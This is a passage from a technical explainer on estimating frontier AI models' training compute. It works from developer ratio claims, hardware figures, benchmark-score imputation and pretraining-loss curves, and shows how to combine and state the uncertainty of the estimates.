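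The most important detail in such a claim is which stage of training it refers to. Suppose Grok-3's reinforcement learning took 5% as much compute as its pretraining. Raising that to 50% would increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold, but total training compute by only 43%. The article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* omitted the stage and reported that training the whole model took more than ten times the processing power used for its predecessor. Based on Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3, that would be more than 4.6e27 FLOP.

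xAI didn't have the chips for that. Grok 4 came out 142 days after Grok-3. In that time, 200,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 1e27 FLOP, or perhaps 1.5e27 in an 8-bit format. Adding all of Grok-3's compute still leaves the total below 2e27, so Musk's hundredfold claim, which implies 3e27, can't be a ratio of operations either. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are only 17x apart.

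xAI also reported that better infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient. Multiplying 17 by 6 gives almost exactly 100, so Musk's figure would make sense as a ratio of effective compute. That is probably a coincidence, since Musk described two tenfold steps.

Rounding also adds error. If rounded to the nearest power of ten, "an order of magnitude" could mean anything from about 3x to about 30x. A range such as "10 to 15 times" is better evidence because it suggests someone checked the figures.

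### Effective compute

Effective compute is actual compute adjusted upward for better methods. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which set out when the company would test its models for dangerous abilities, estimates that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2x a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8x, and that improvements after pretraining were worth 3x. The last figure is an informal estimate.

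4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Suppose a model took 2e25 FLOP to train, and its successor a year later has 35 times the effective compute. Multiplying gives 7e26 FLOP, but if the successor's training used only 4.2 times as many operations, the true figure is 8.4e25 and the estimate is more than eight times too high. To recover the number of operations, an outsider has to divide the estimate by the gain from better methods, which developers rarely publish.

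The term "effective compute" has two meanings even within this policy. The yearly growth of 35x includes improvements made after pretraining, and would be about 12x without them. But for deciding when to test a model, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining and to measure later improvements in calendar time, because it had no metric for them.

A statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much the definition matters. Anthropic (2023) had promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describes the model as better, faster and cheaper to run than Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic stated that the new model did not reach the fourfold threshold. Some readers were surprised, because it solved 64% of problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus, and they disagreed about what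 Anthropic had measured.

Their disagreement is easiest to see with two imaginary models that use the same methods:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2e24 FLOP |
| Model B | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6e24 FLOP |

Model B is overtrained, and we assume that it performs as well as model A. If effective compute measures performance, the two models have the same effective compute, but if it means operations multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, B has three times as much as A.

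Anthropic's wording favors the performance reading. The 2023 policy proposes tracking capabilities, for example by how well a model predicts text, and the 2025 policy defines a K-fold increase as the performance gain from K times the baseline's training compute. The performance reading makes the statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet less useful for estimating compute. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6e25 FLOP. On the operations reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less than 6.4e25 FLOP, four times as much, provided Anthropic's methods hadn't become worse. On the performance reading, a model as overtrained as B could have taken up to 1.9e26 FLOP.

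### Inflection-2.5 and a rival's model as anchor

The claim in Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) is unusually clear about the unit. The company wrote that the model had used "only 40% the training FLOPs" of GPT-4. With Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that gives:

0.40 × 2.1e25 = 8.4e24 FLOP

Epoch AI nevertheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0e25 FLOP. Inflection AI had reported that figure for its previous model, Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute because it does better on a range of benchmarks.

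That assumption is debatable, since a developer with better methods can build a better model with less compute, and Inflection AI was advertising its efficiency. The entry is safer if Inflection-2.5 began as Inflection-2 and was trained further, because its total would then include the earlier 1.0e25. This is plausible because the announcements came only three and a half months apart and the company called the new model "upgraded".

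The two figures differ by 19%, far less than the uncertainty in either. The choice matters only because they fall on either side of 1e25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold and the cutoff for Epoch AI's list of large models. Inflection-2.5 is on the list because of the assumption, since the company's ratio would put it below the cutoff.

The ratio also depends on a figure for GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI has never published, so Inflection AI must have relied on a leak, private information or its own estimate. An outsider can recover the company's figure for its own model by multiplying 40% by whatever Inflection AI believed GPT-4's compute to be, even if that belief was wrong. If it believed 2.5e25, the answer is 1.0e25. A developer comparing two of its own models knows both figures, so its ratios deserve more trust.

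### Grok-2, Grok-3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3.0e25 FLOP to train, based on its training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk's announcement that pretraining Grok-3 had taken ten times as much compute, which implies 3.0e26 FLOP. At the launch, xAI's researchers put the ratio at 10 to 15, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), which raises the top of the range to 4.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which relies on hardware, is 4.6e26 FLOP.

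The number of chips alone isn't enough to tell which ratio is right, because the ratio of operations also depends on how long each run lasted and how fast its chips ran. Grok-2 trained on about 8,000 chips, according to R&D World, and xAI built its Colossus cluster with 100,000 H100s, so the chip count rose about 12.5x.

R&D World also reported a more helpful figure, that Grok-3 took about 200 million chip-hours to train. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, those hours would yield 2.8e26 FLOP, close to what Musk's ratio implies. Reaching 4.6e26 FLOP would require 65% of that peak.

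Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knows about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up from there. It estimates total compute at about 5e26 FLOP, and warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague".

Ceiling: 2.46e8 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 = 8.8e26 FLOP

Implied utilization: 5e26 ÷ 8.8e26 = 57%

That utilization would be remarkably high for a 16-bit run on a cluster this size, especially one that included a lot of reinforcement learning. Subtracting the Grok-3 figures from those for Grok 4 leaves 46 million chip-hours and about 4e25 FLOP, which implies roughly 24% utilization for the added training. This estimate is crude because 5e26 is rounded, but 24% is plausible, so the high value seems to come from the Grok-3 estimate.

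The most likely explanation for the high utilization figures is that xAI trained in 8 bits. Relative to the H100's 8-bit peak, utilization falls from 65% to 32% for Grok-3 and from 57% to 29% for Grok 4, both of which are normal. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so its database would not discount an 8-bit run. If xAI instead trained in 16 bits at 40% utilization, Grok-3 took 2.8e26 FLOP and Grok 4 at most 3.5e26. Either way, Grok 4 is well above California's threshold of 1e26.

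The figure of 246 million hours is also uncertain. xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as "at pretraining scale". If that means it used as many chip-hours as Grok-3's pretraining, and Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok-3, the total would be around 400 million. Epoch AI evidently assumed a much smaller increase over Grok-3.

### How errors grow along a chain

Each ratio adds its own uncertainty to that of the anchor. The table assumes that the anchor and every ratio are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5:

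| Ratios applied to the anchor | Combined error if independent | Error if all are wrong in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50x | 1.50x |
| 1 | 1.77x | 2.25x |
| 2 | 2.02x | 3.38x |
| 3 | 2.25x | 5.06x |

The last column matters more here than it does for other methods, because companies that want to show off their scale tend to round up every time, and those that want to look efficient tend to round down.

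Misreading one ratio in a chain causes a larger error than all this rounding. In Musk's chain from Grok-2 to Grok 4, the first tenfold step was too low if Epoch AI is right that the true ratio was 15. The second was about nine times too high as a measure of total compute, because the tenfold increase applied only to reinforcement learning.

An error in the anchor changes every estimate scaled from it by the same factor. If GPT-4 took 1.4e25 FLOP instead of 2.1e25, the 40% claim implies 5.6e24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5. Epoch AI also starts near GPT-4 when estimating Anthropic's models. It places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a similar scale, suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 may be scaled up from there, and reasons that Claude Opus 4, as a larger model, took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its range for Opus 4 is 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. An error in the GPT-4 figure would change these estimates less than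 Inflection-2.5's, because Anthropic's remarks about cost provide some independent evidence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute.

An error in the number of chip-hours can also affect estimates of things other than compute. Epoch AI used the 246 million chip-hours to estimate that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh of electricity and about 750 million liters of water, cost $490 million and emitted 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. If the true number of hours was 400 million, all four estimates are too low by almost 40%. In a separate article, Epoch AI used the cost of Grok 4 as a guide to the cost of GPT-4.5.

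An error in the anchor changes every estimate in the chain by the same factor, so detecting it requires a figure from outside the chain, such as the 1.0e25 FLOP that Inflection AI published for Inflection-2. Recording the ratio and the anchor separately lets anyone redo the multiplication when a better figure for the anchor appears.

### Version numbers

People sometimes infer from a model's name how much more training compute it used than its predecessor. This worked for OpenAI's models up to GPT-4, because training compute rose about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT generation, according to Epoch AI. Another hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at 2.1e27 FLOP, about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. A further hundredfold increase would put GPT-6 at 2.1e29 FLOP, about 40 times what all the chips OpenAI had in December 2025 could perform in 90 days.

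The pattern broke because a company can choose a model's name after seeing how good the model is. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. It based this prediction on OpenAI's growing supply of chips and the limits of scaling up post-training alone, which are much better evidence than a model's version number.

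Other developers' model names don't track compute consistently either, so a new version number is at most a reason to look for other evidence. Epoch AI estimates that compute rose 15x from Grok-2 to Grok-3 and about 1.1x from Grok-3 to Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 share a number, but the estimate for Opus is three times as high. A newer and better model also doesn't always take much more compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

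### Statements about thresholds

Sometimes a developer says only that a model's training compute was above or below a round number. For example, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26-FLOP model. This gives an upper bound. Entering 1e26 as the estimate would be a mistake, because the statement would also be true of a model trained with 2e25 FLOP.

A bound becomes an estimate when there is another on the opposite side. When nothing favors one end over the other, the natural central value is the geometric midpoint. For Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is:

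√(1.1e25 × 1.0e26) = 3.3e25 FLOP

Epoch AI's central figure is 3.4e25. Anyone who quotes it without the range makes it look far more precise than it is.

Lower bounds are also common. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.1 as above 1e25 FLOP, based on its performance and the hardware OpenAI had by then, but gives no point estimate. This is the right way to record such evidence, because one would have to be invented.

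Wording matters as much for bounds as for ratios. According to a statement attributed to Anthropic's Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. This doesn't set a limit for any particular model, because "most" allows exceptions and the largest model is the most likely exception.

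## Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Developers that disclose nothing about how they trained a model still publish its benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an estimator can infer a model's training compute from that of other models with the same scores. Epoch AI calls this method imputation and used it to estimate the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (6.4e25 FLOP).

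### Reading a score backward

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, then fits a sigmoid for each benchmark. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. It is flat at the bottom, where models are guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near full marks. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a sigmoid that allows for guessing is:

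Score = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here g is the score from pure guessing, a sets the steepness, and b is the value of x at which a model is halfway between guessing and full marks. For a model with unknown compute, the estimator solves for x:

x = b + (1 ÷ a) × ln((score − g) ÷ (1 − score))

GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, makes a handy example because Epoch AI published scores and compute side by side. Each question has four options, so g is 0.25. Llama 3 8B scored 30% after 7.2e23 FLOP of training, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% after 3.8e25. The curve through those two points has a = 1.16 and b = 26.12. GPT-4o scored 49%, which gives:

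x = 26.12 + (1 ÷ 1.16) × ln(0.24 ÷ 0.51) = 25.47

Training compute ≈ 10^25.47 ≈ 3.0e25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8e25. This is close to the curve's estimate, partly because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B have such similar scores that errors in the curve have little effect. However, raising or lowering GPT-4o's score by its standard error of 2.6 points gives estimates ranging from 2.2e25 to 4.1e25.

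Epoch AI repeats the inversion for every benchmark with a score for the model and takes the median. If five benchmarks imply 1e25, 2e25, 3e25, 4e25 and 4e26, the median is 3e25, while the outlier raises the mean to 1e26. The median doesn't help when all the estimates are off in the same direction, as they are if the model was trained more efficiently than the models on the curve.

### Why the curve starts from Llama 3

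GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. On the curve above, that corresponds to 2.0e24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4 is older than the Llama 3 models, and its developers needed more compute to reach the same score. If the curve kept the same steepness but ran through GPT-4's point, the estimate for GPT-4o would be 3.2e26 FLOP.

Less efficient models need more compute to reach a given score, so including them in the fit raises every estimate. Most of the models whose compute Epoch AI wanted to estimate were leading models from 2024, which it considered likely to be more efficient than Llama 3. So it first fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone, then kept only models that scored at least as high as that curve predicts for their compute.

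This reduces the bias but does not remove it. The method still overestimates the compute of a model that is more efficient than the average model in the restricted group. The restriction also makes the method unsuitable for a model whose training went badly, since its low scores would produce an estimate far below the compute its developer used.

### How well it did on known models

Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving out one at a time and also the three sizes of Llama 3 together:

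| Left out | True compute | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2x too high |

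The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that needs no information about the training run, but it rests on only seven estimates. Without DeepSeek-V2, the average would be 1.8. The largest Llama model appears twice, and its estimate rises from 2.6e25 to 4.6e25 when the smaller Llama models are also left out of the fit, even though its scores are the same.

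DeepSeek-V2 is the only mixture-of-experts model in the table, which probably explains why its compute estimate was the least accurate. It has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token, so it can store far more than a dense model trained with the same compute. It scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took over six times as much compute. The two-point curve overestimates DeepSeek-V2's training compute by more than a factor of ten, at 1.2e25 FLOP. Leading closed models are now probably mixture-of-experts models too, so a curve fitted mostly to dense models would also overestimate their compute.

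Scores can also help identify models worth investigating, which is less demanding than estimating their compute. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, it looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all of which it estimates used at least that much compute. Passing this screen only leads to further investigation, so a misleading score does little harm.

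### Newer models look larger than they are

Better methods let each year's models reach a given score with less compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much less by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and modeled each score as the sum of four effects:

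ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + what is left over

This is also a sigmoid, with extra terms that shift it sideways. The coefficient 0.79 means that raising a score from 50% to 60% by scale alone takes about 3.3 times as much compute.

From the first period in the data to the last, progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5x a year. Estimating a new model's compute from its score, using a curve fitted to models a year older, will therefore give a figure about 3.5x too high. For Level 5 of MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11x.

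Dividing the estimate by 3.5 for each year of difference is better than making no correction, but 3.5 is an average that few models match. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. Estimating a Microsoft model's compute from a curve fitted to DeepSeek's models would therefore give a figure about 26 times too high.

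Benchmark scores are a poor guide to compute even when the developer is known. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient on MMLU-Pro as those at the 10th. Two models from the same company, trained in the same period with the same compute, could plausibly score 35% and 66% on that benchmark. On MATH Level 5 the gap in efficiency was 186-fold, which Mertens and colleagues think may reflect deliberate training for mathematics.

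If a factor of 41 separates the 10th and 90th percentiles, four models in five lie within about 6.4x of the middle. Epoch AI's average error of 2.2x is much smaller, but the two studies used different samples and methods. Mertens and colleagues included hundreds of small models, some specialized, and used one benchmark at a time. Epoch AI tested large general-purpose models and took a median over several benchmarks. The wider spread is a better guide to the likely error for a small model, a model tuned for one subject, or any model with only one published score.

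Scores track compute more closely among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, because the compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data, far more than any difference in efficiency. This supports using scores to distinguish a 1e23 FLOP model from a 1e26 FLOP one, but it is less helpful for comparing two rivals released in the same month, whose compute may differ by only a factor of two or three.

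Overtraining can make the estimate too low. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), found that benchmark accuracy can be predicted from the training budget with a simple formula when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. Developers that overtrain a model raise that ratio, and imputation would miss the extra compute. How far this offsets the overestimate from better methods depends on the ratio, which closed developers don't publish.

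### Scores that rise without more pretraining

Google's February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% on GPQA Diamond, and its September 2024 version scored 58%. On the two-point curve, those scores correspond to 1.8e25 and 8.3e25 FLOP. The shared name suggests that both versions came from one pretrained model. If so, better post-training raised the score as much as 4.6 times the compute would have.

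Distillation makes compute harder to infer from a benchmark score. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate 1.5 Pro, and an August 2024 version of Flash scored 50%, which converts to 3.4e25 FLOP. That is almost twice the estimate for the February version of 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Flash "implicitly includes training compute of 1.5 Pro". Including the teacher's compute is one way to count, but a total for Flash's own final training run would exclude it, and we can't separate the two from the score alone.

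This problem is most severe for reasoning models, and Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to them. These models use extra compute while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. When Epoch AI compared ways of describing recent progress, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

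Inferring compute from benchmark scores would fail badly for OpenAI's o3, as a comparison by Anthropic shows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. On a similar index from Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. At that rate, closing the 22-point gap would take more than three and a half years, during which frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, would rise more than 300-fold. Multiplying Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4o by that increase gives about 1e28 FLOP for o3. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024 would have needed over two years to do that much arithmetic.

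Fitting a separate curve for reasoning models would require many such models with known training compute, including the compute used for reinforcement learning, and developers have disclosed this figure for very few. A reasoning model's score also depends on how long the user lets it think. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking above GPT-4.5, though the chips and money involved suggest that GPT-4.5 took much more training compute.

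Epoch AI gives only a lower bound of 1e25 FLOP for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reasons that each was probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that OpenAI and Google had enough chips for training on that scale. It thinks the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was released later than the others, and better methods would have made the estimate too high.

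### Benchmarks that are too easy, too hard or too familiar

Compute estimates are less reliable where the sigmoid is flat, because a small difference in score implies a large difference in compute. On the GPQA Diamond curve, scores of 50% and 52% imply compute that differs by a factor of 1.3. For scores of 97% and 99%, the factor is 9, and a couple of wrongly marked questions could account for the whole gap. Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can also hold the best possible score below 100%, in which case a perfect model's score corresponds to an arbitrary point on the curve. By late 2026, the best models were scoring near the maximum on many of the benchmarks that Epoch AI used for models from 2024.

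The formula doesn't work for models that score at or below the level expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, which is exactly that level, so the formula requires the logarithm of zero. Mistral 7B scored 14%, which makes the logarithm's argument negative. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP had difficulty beating guessing on this test, and some did worse because they got the answer format wrong. The Llama 3 8B score in the worked example was only five points above guessing, with a standard error of four points, so it would be a poor reference point for estimating another small model's compute.

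Training data can also contain the test questions, often because somebody posted them online. A model that has memorized the answers scores higher without using more compute. Taking the median across benchmarks helps if one benchmark leaked and several others didn't. But the older benchmarks, which have scores for the most models, have also had longer to spread across the web.

Developers train their models for different strengths. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and looked for results that didn't fit it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An estimator who used only coding tests would therefore overestimate the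 compute of Claude models and underestimate that of Gemini models. Developers also choose which scores to announce, so the published scores are unlikely to be a neutral selection.

### Why imputed values can't go back into the data

A model whose compute was inferred from its benchmark score will always lie on the curve used to infer it. If GPT-4o were added back to the GPQA Diamond data at 3.0e25 FLOP, it would fit perfectly, however much compute it really took. A few dozen such entries would make scores appear to follow compute much more closely than they do. They would also hide progress in methods, because any gain from better methods would already have been counted as extra compute.

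Epoch AI says that anyone studying how benchmark results relate to compute should exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores. Its database has a field for the estimation method, which makes these estimates easy to filter out. Someone who copies the figures from a chart or a news article won't have that field.

The problem can arise even in careful work. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and tokens, but OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4.5, their top-scoring model, so its compute must be an outside estimate. If that estimate came from test scores, GPT-4.5's place in the regression is partly circular. This matters because GPT-4.5 is one of the two models they use to explain progress at the frontier.

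### Video and image models

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI used people's preferences to compare them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported training compute is slightly below 1e25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 beat Movie Gen in user preference tests and on leaderboards, and both companies had more than enough chips to train at that scale. Epoch AI lists these two models and Veo 3 as above 1e25 FLOP, without giving specific estimates. If a model came out within a year of Movie Gen and looked worse, Epoch AI assumed that it took less compute to train.

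This argument depends heavily on which chips were available, because viewers may prefer a video for its style, and a model may be better because it was trained on better data. Kling and Seedance, two models from Chinese companies, also performed well. Given the chips available, Epoch AI thinks they were probably below the compute threshold, but it couldn't rule out that they exceeded it.

Epoch AI compared image models with Stable Diffusion 3, which took less than 1e23 FLOP to train, and concluded that no image model had used more than 1e25 FLOP. Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025, but its developer was unlikely to have the resources for a 1e25 FLOP run, so the ranking would have misled anyone who ignored the size of the company.

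### Whether pretraining loss is a better signal

The pretraining-loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 are another possible signal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's curve, which goes back to GPT-3.5, and argued that the measure should become a way to compare developers. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve.

To measure loss, a developer gives a pretrained model text it hasn't seen and checks the probability the model assigned to each correct next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. OpenAI labels this log-perplexity in its chart. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives GPT-4o's loss as 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40.5% for the correct token. GPT-4.5's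 loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6%.

As a guide to pretraining compute, loss has real advantages over benchmark scores. Besides being unaffected by reinforcement learning, it has no perfect score to run up against. When a developer scales up one method of training, loss also falls predictably with compute, along what Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as a power law. A common version is:

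Loss = E + A ÷ compute^α

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For two models trained by the same method, the ratio of compute is:

Compute ratio = ((first loss − E) ÷ (second loss − E))^(1 ÷ α)

An outsider can't reliably apply this method to GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, because the result depends heavily on E. If α is 0.15, roughly what the Chinchilla paper's fitted formula implies, then GPT-4.5 took 2.7 times the compute of GPT-4o if E is 0.7 and 8 times if E is 0.8. OpenAI hasn't published E or α for its code. The formula also assumes that OpenAI's methods didn't improve between the two models.

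The order of the models is more informative than any ratio. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss although they came out nearly three years apart, while GPT-4.5 is close to GPT-5.5. This fits the view that OpenAI pretrained its first GPT-5 models on a smaller scale than GPT-4.5, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI could have overtrained a small model with a lot of compute and still had a middling loss.

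Better training methods can lower pretraining loss without more compute, just as they can raise benchmark scores. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. More compute or better training could explain the change. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that it was both, with two years of accumulated research arriving just as OpenAI resumed scaling up after a long delay. That is a sensible default explanation, but the loss curve can't show how much each contributed. Capability indexes didn't speed up in the same way, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), so someone estimating compute from scores would reach a different conclusion about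 2026 than someone using loss.

Comparing OpenAI's loss with Anthropic's is even harder. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company tests on its own data in its own units. The data affects the loss because any model can predict code more easily when it is written in a consistent style. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects it. If one tokenizer needs 10% fewer tokens for the same passage, each token carries more information, and an equally good model's loss rises from 0.904 to about 1.004. That increase is more than three times the gap in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's own chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

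Differences in training data also make it harder to infer compute from benchmark scores, because better data lets a model reach the same score with less compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models by benchmarks because loss on one fixed set of text isn't a fair measure for models trained on different data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well even if it used less compute than the model it is compared with.

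Some of these problems can be solved for open models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, using the same recent text and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Results on code and ordinary web text were similar. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year. Someone estimating compute from that index would infer steady growth even where pretraining hadn't improved.

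Outsiders can't repeat this for closed models, because developers restrict access to the probabilities and rarely release the pretrained version. Even if the companies ran a shared test themselves, the results would rank their models by how well they predict text, not by compute, because one company could match another's loss with a fraction of the compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would make the conversion possible for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI would have to publish the figures that outsiders are trying to infer.

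## Combining estimates and stating the uncertainty

Different methods can give very different estimates for the same model. For GPT-4.5, the estimate from benchmark scores is 6.4e25 FLOP, while the estimate from the likely number of chips and length of the training run is about four times as high. Whether to average the two, trust one, or look for a mistake depends on how uncertain each one is.

### Why errors go on a log scale

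Suppose a model took 1e26 FLOP to train. Estimates of 3e26 and 3.3e25 FLOP are both off by a factor of three, but the high one is off by 2e26 FLOP and the low one by 6.7e25. On a log scale, both are off by ln 3, or about 1.1.

Logarithms also give a more sensible average. The arithmetic mean of 1e25 and 1e27 is about 5e26, which is 50 times the lower estimate but only half the higher one. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean, 1e26, which is a factor of ten from both.

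Taking logarithms also turns the multiplication in the hardware formula into addition:

ln(compute) = ln(chips) + ln(seconds) + ln(peak FLOP/s) + ln(utilization)

The variance of each term is the square of its standard deviation. If the terms are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances. This is why the formula for combining errors squares the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares and takes the square root.

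All the factors have to refer to the same level of confidence. Some sources give an 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) and others a 90% interval (5th to 95th). If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 90% interval extends 1.645. The ratio of these widths is also about 1.28, so raising an 80% factor to the power of 1.28 converts it to a 90% factor. A factor of 2, for example, becomes 2.4.

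### GPT-4.5 from its hardware

Epoch AI gives its ranges for the number of chips and days used to train GPT-4.5 as 10th and 90th percentiles. It doesn't state percentiles for its usual utilization range of 0.3 to 0.5, so treating those figures as 10th and 90th percentiles is an assumption.

| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint | Error factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | 1.58 | 57% |
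| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | 1.35 | 25% |
| Utilization | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.29 | 18% |

The midpoints give the median estimate:

63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × 9.89e14 × 0.39 ≈ 2.6e26 FLOP

The error factors give the spread:

ln k = √( (ln 1.58)² + (ln 1.35)² + (ln 1.29)² ) ≈ 0.61, so k ≈ 1.8

The 80% interval is therefore 1.4e26 to 4.7e26 FLOP. The 90% interval is 1.2e26 to 5.6e26, or a factor of 2.2 either way.

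The last column of the table shows that the chip count deserves more research than utilization. Learning the exact chip count would reduce the 80% factor from 1.8 to 1.5, while learning the exact utilization would reduce it only to 1.7.

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high values, gives a wider range of 9.2e25 to 7.0e26. This range covers about 97% of the probability, though people sometimes report such a range as if it had the same confidence level as the inputs.

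### Doing it by simulation

The estimator can also combine the inputs by simulation. In each trial, a program draws a chip count, a duration and a utilization at random and multiplies them by the peak speed. One trial might draw 52,000 chips, 140 days and 35%, which gives 2.2e26 FLOP. After many thousands of trials, the estimator sorts the results and reads off the median and the percentiles. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on the log scale, the results match the formula's.

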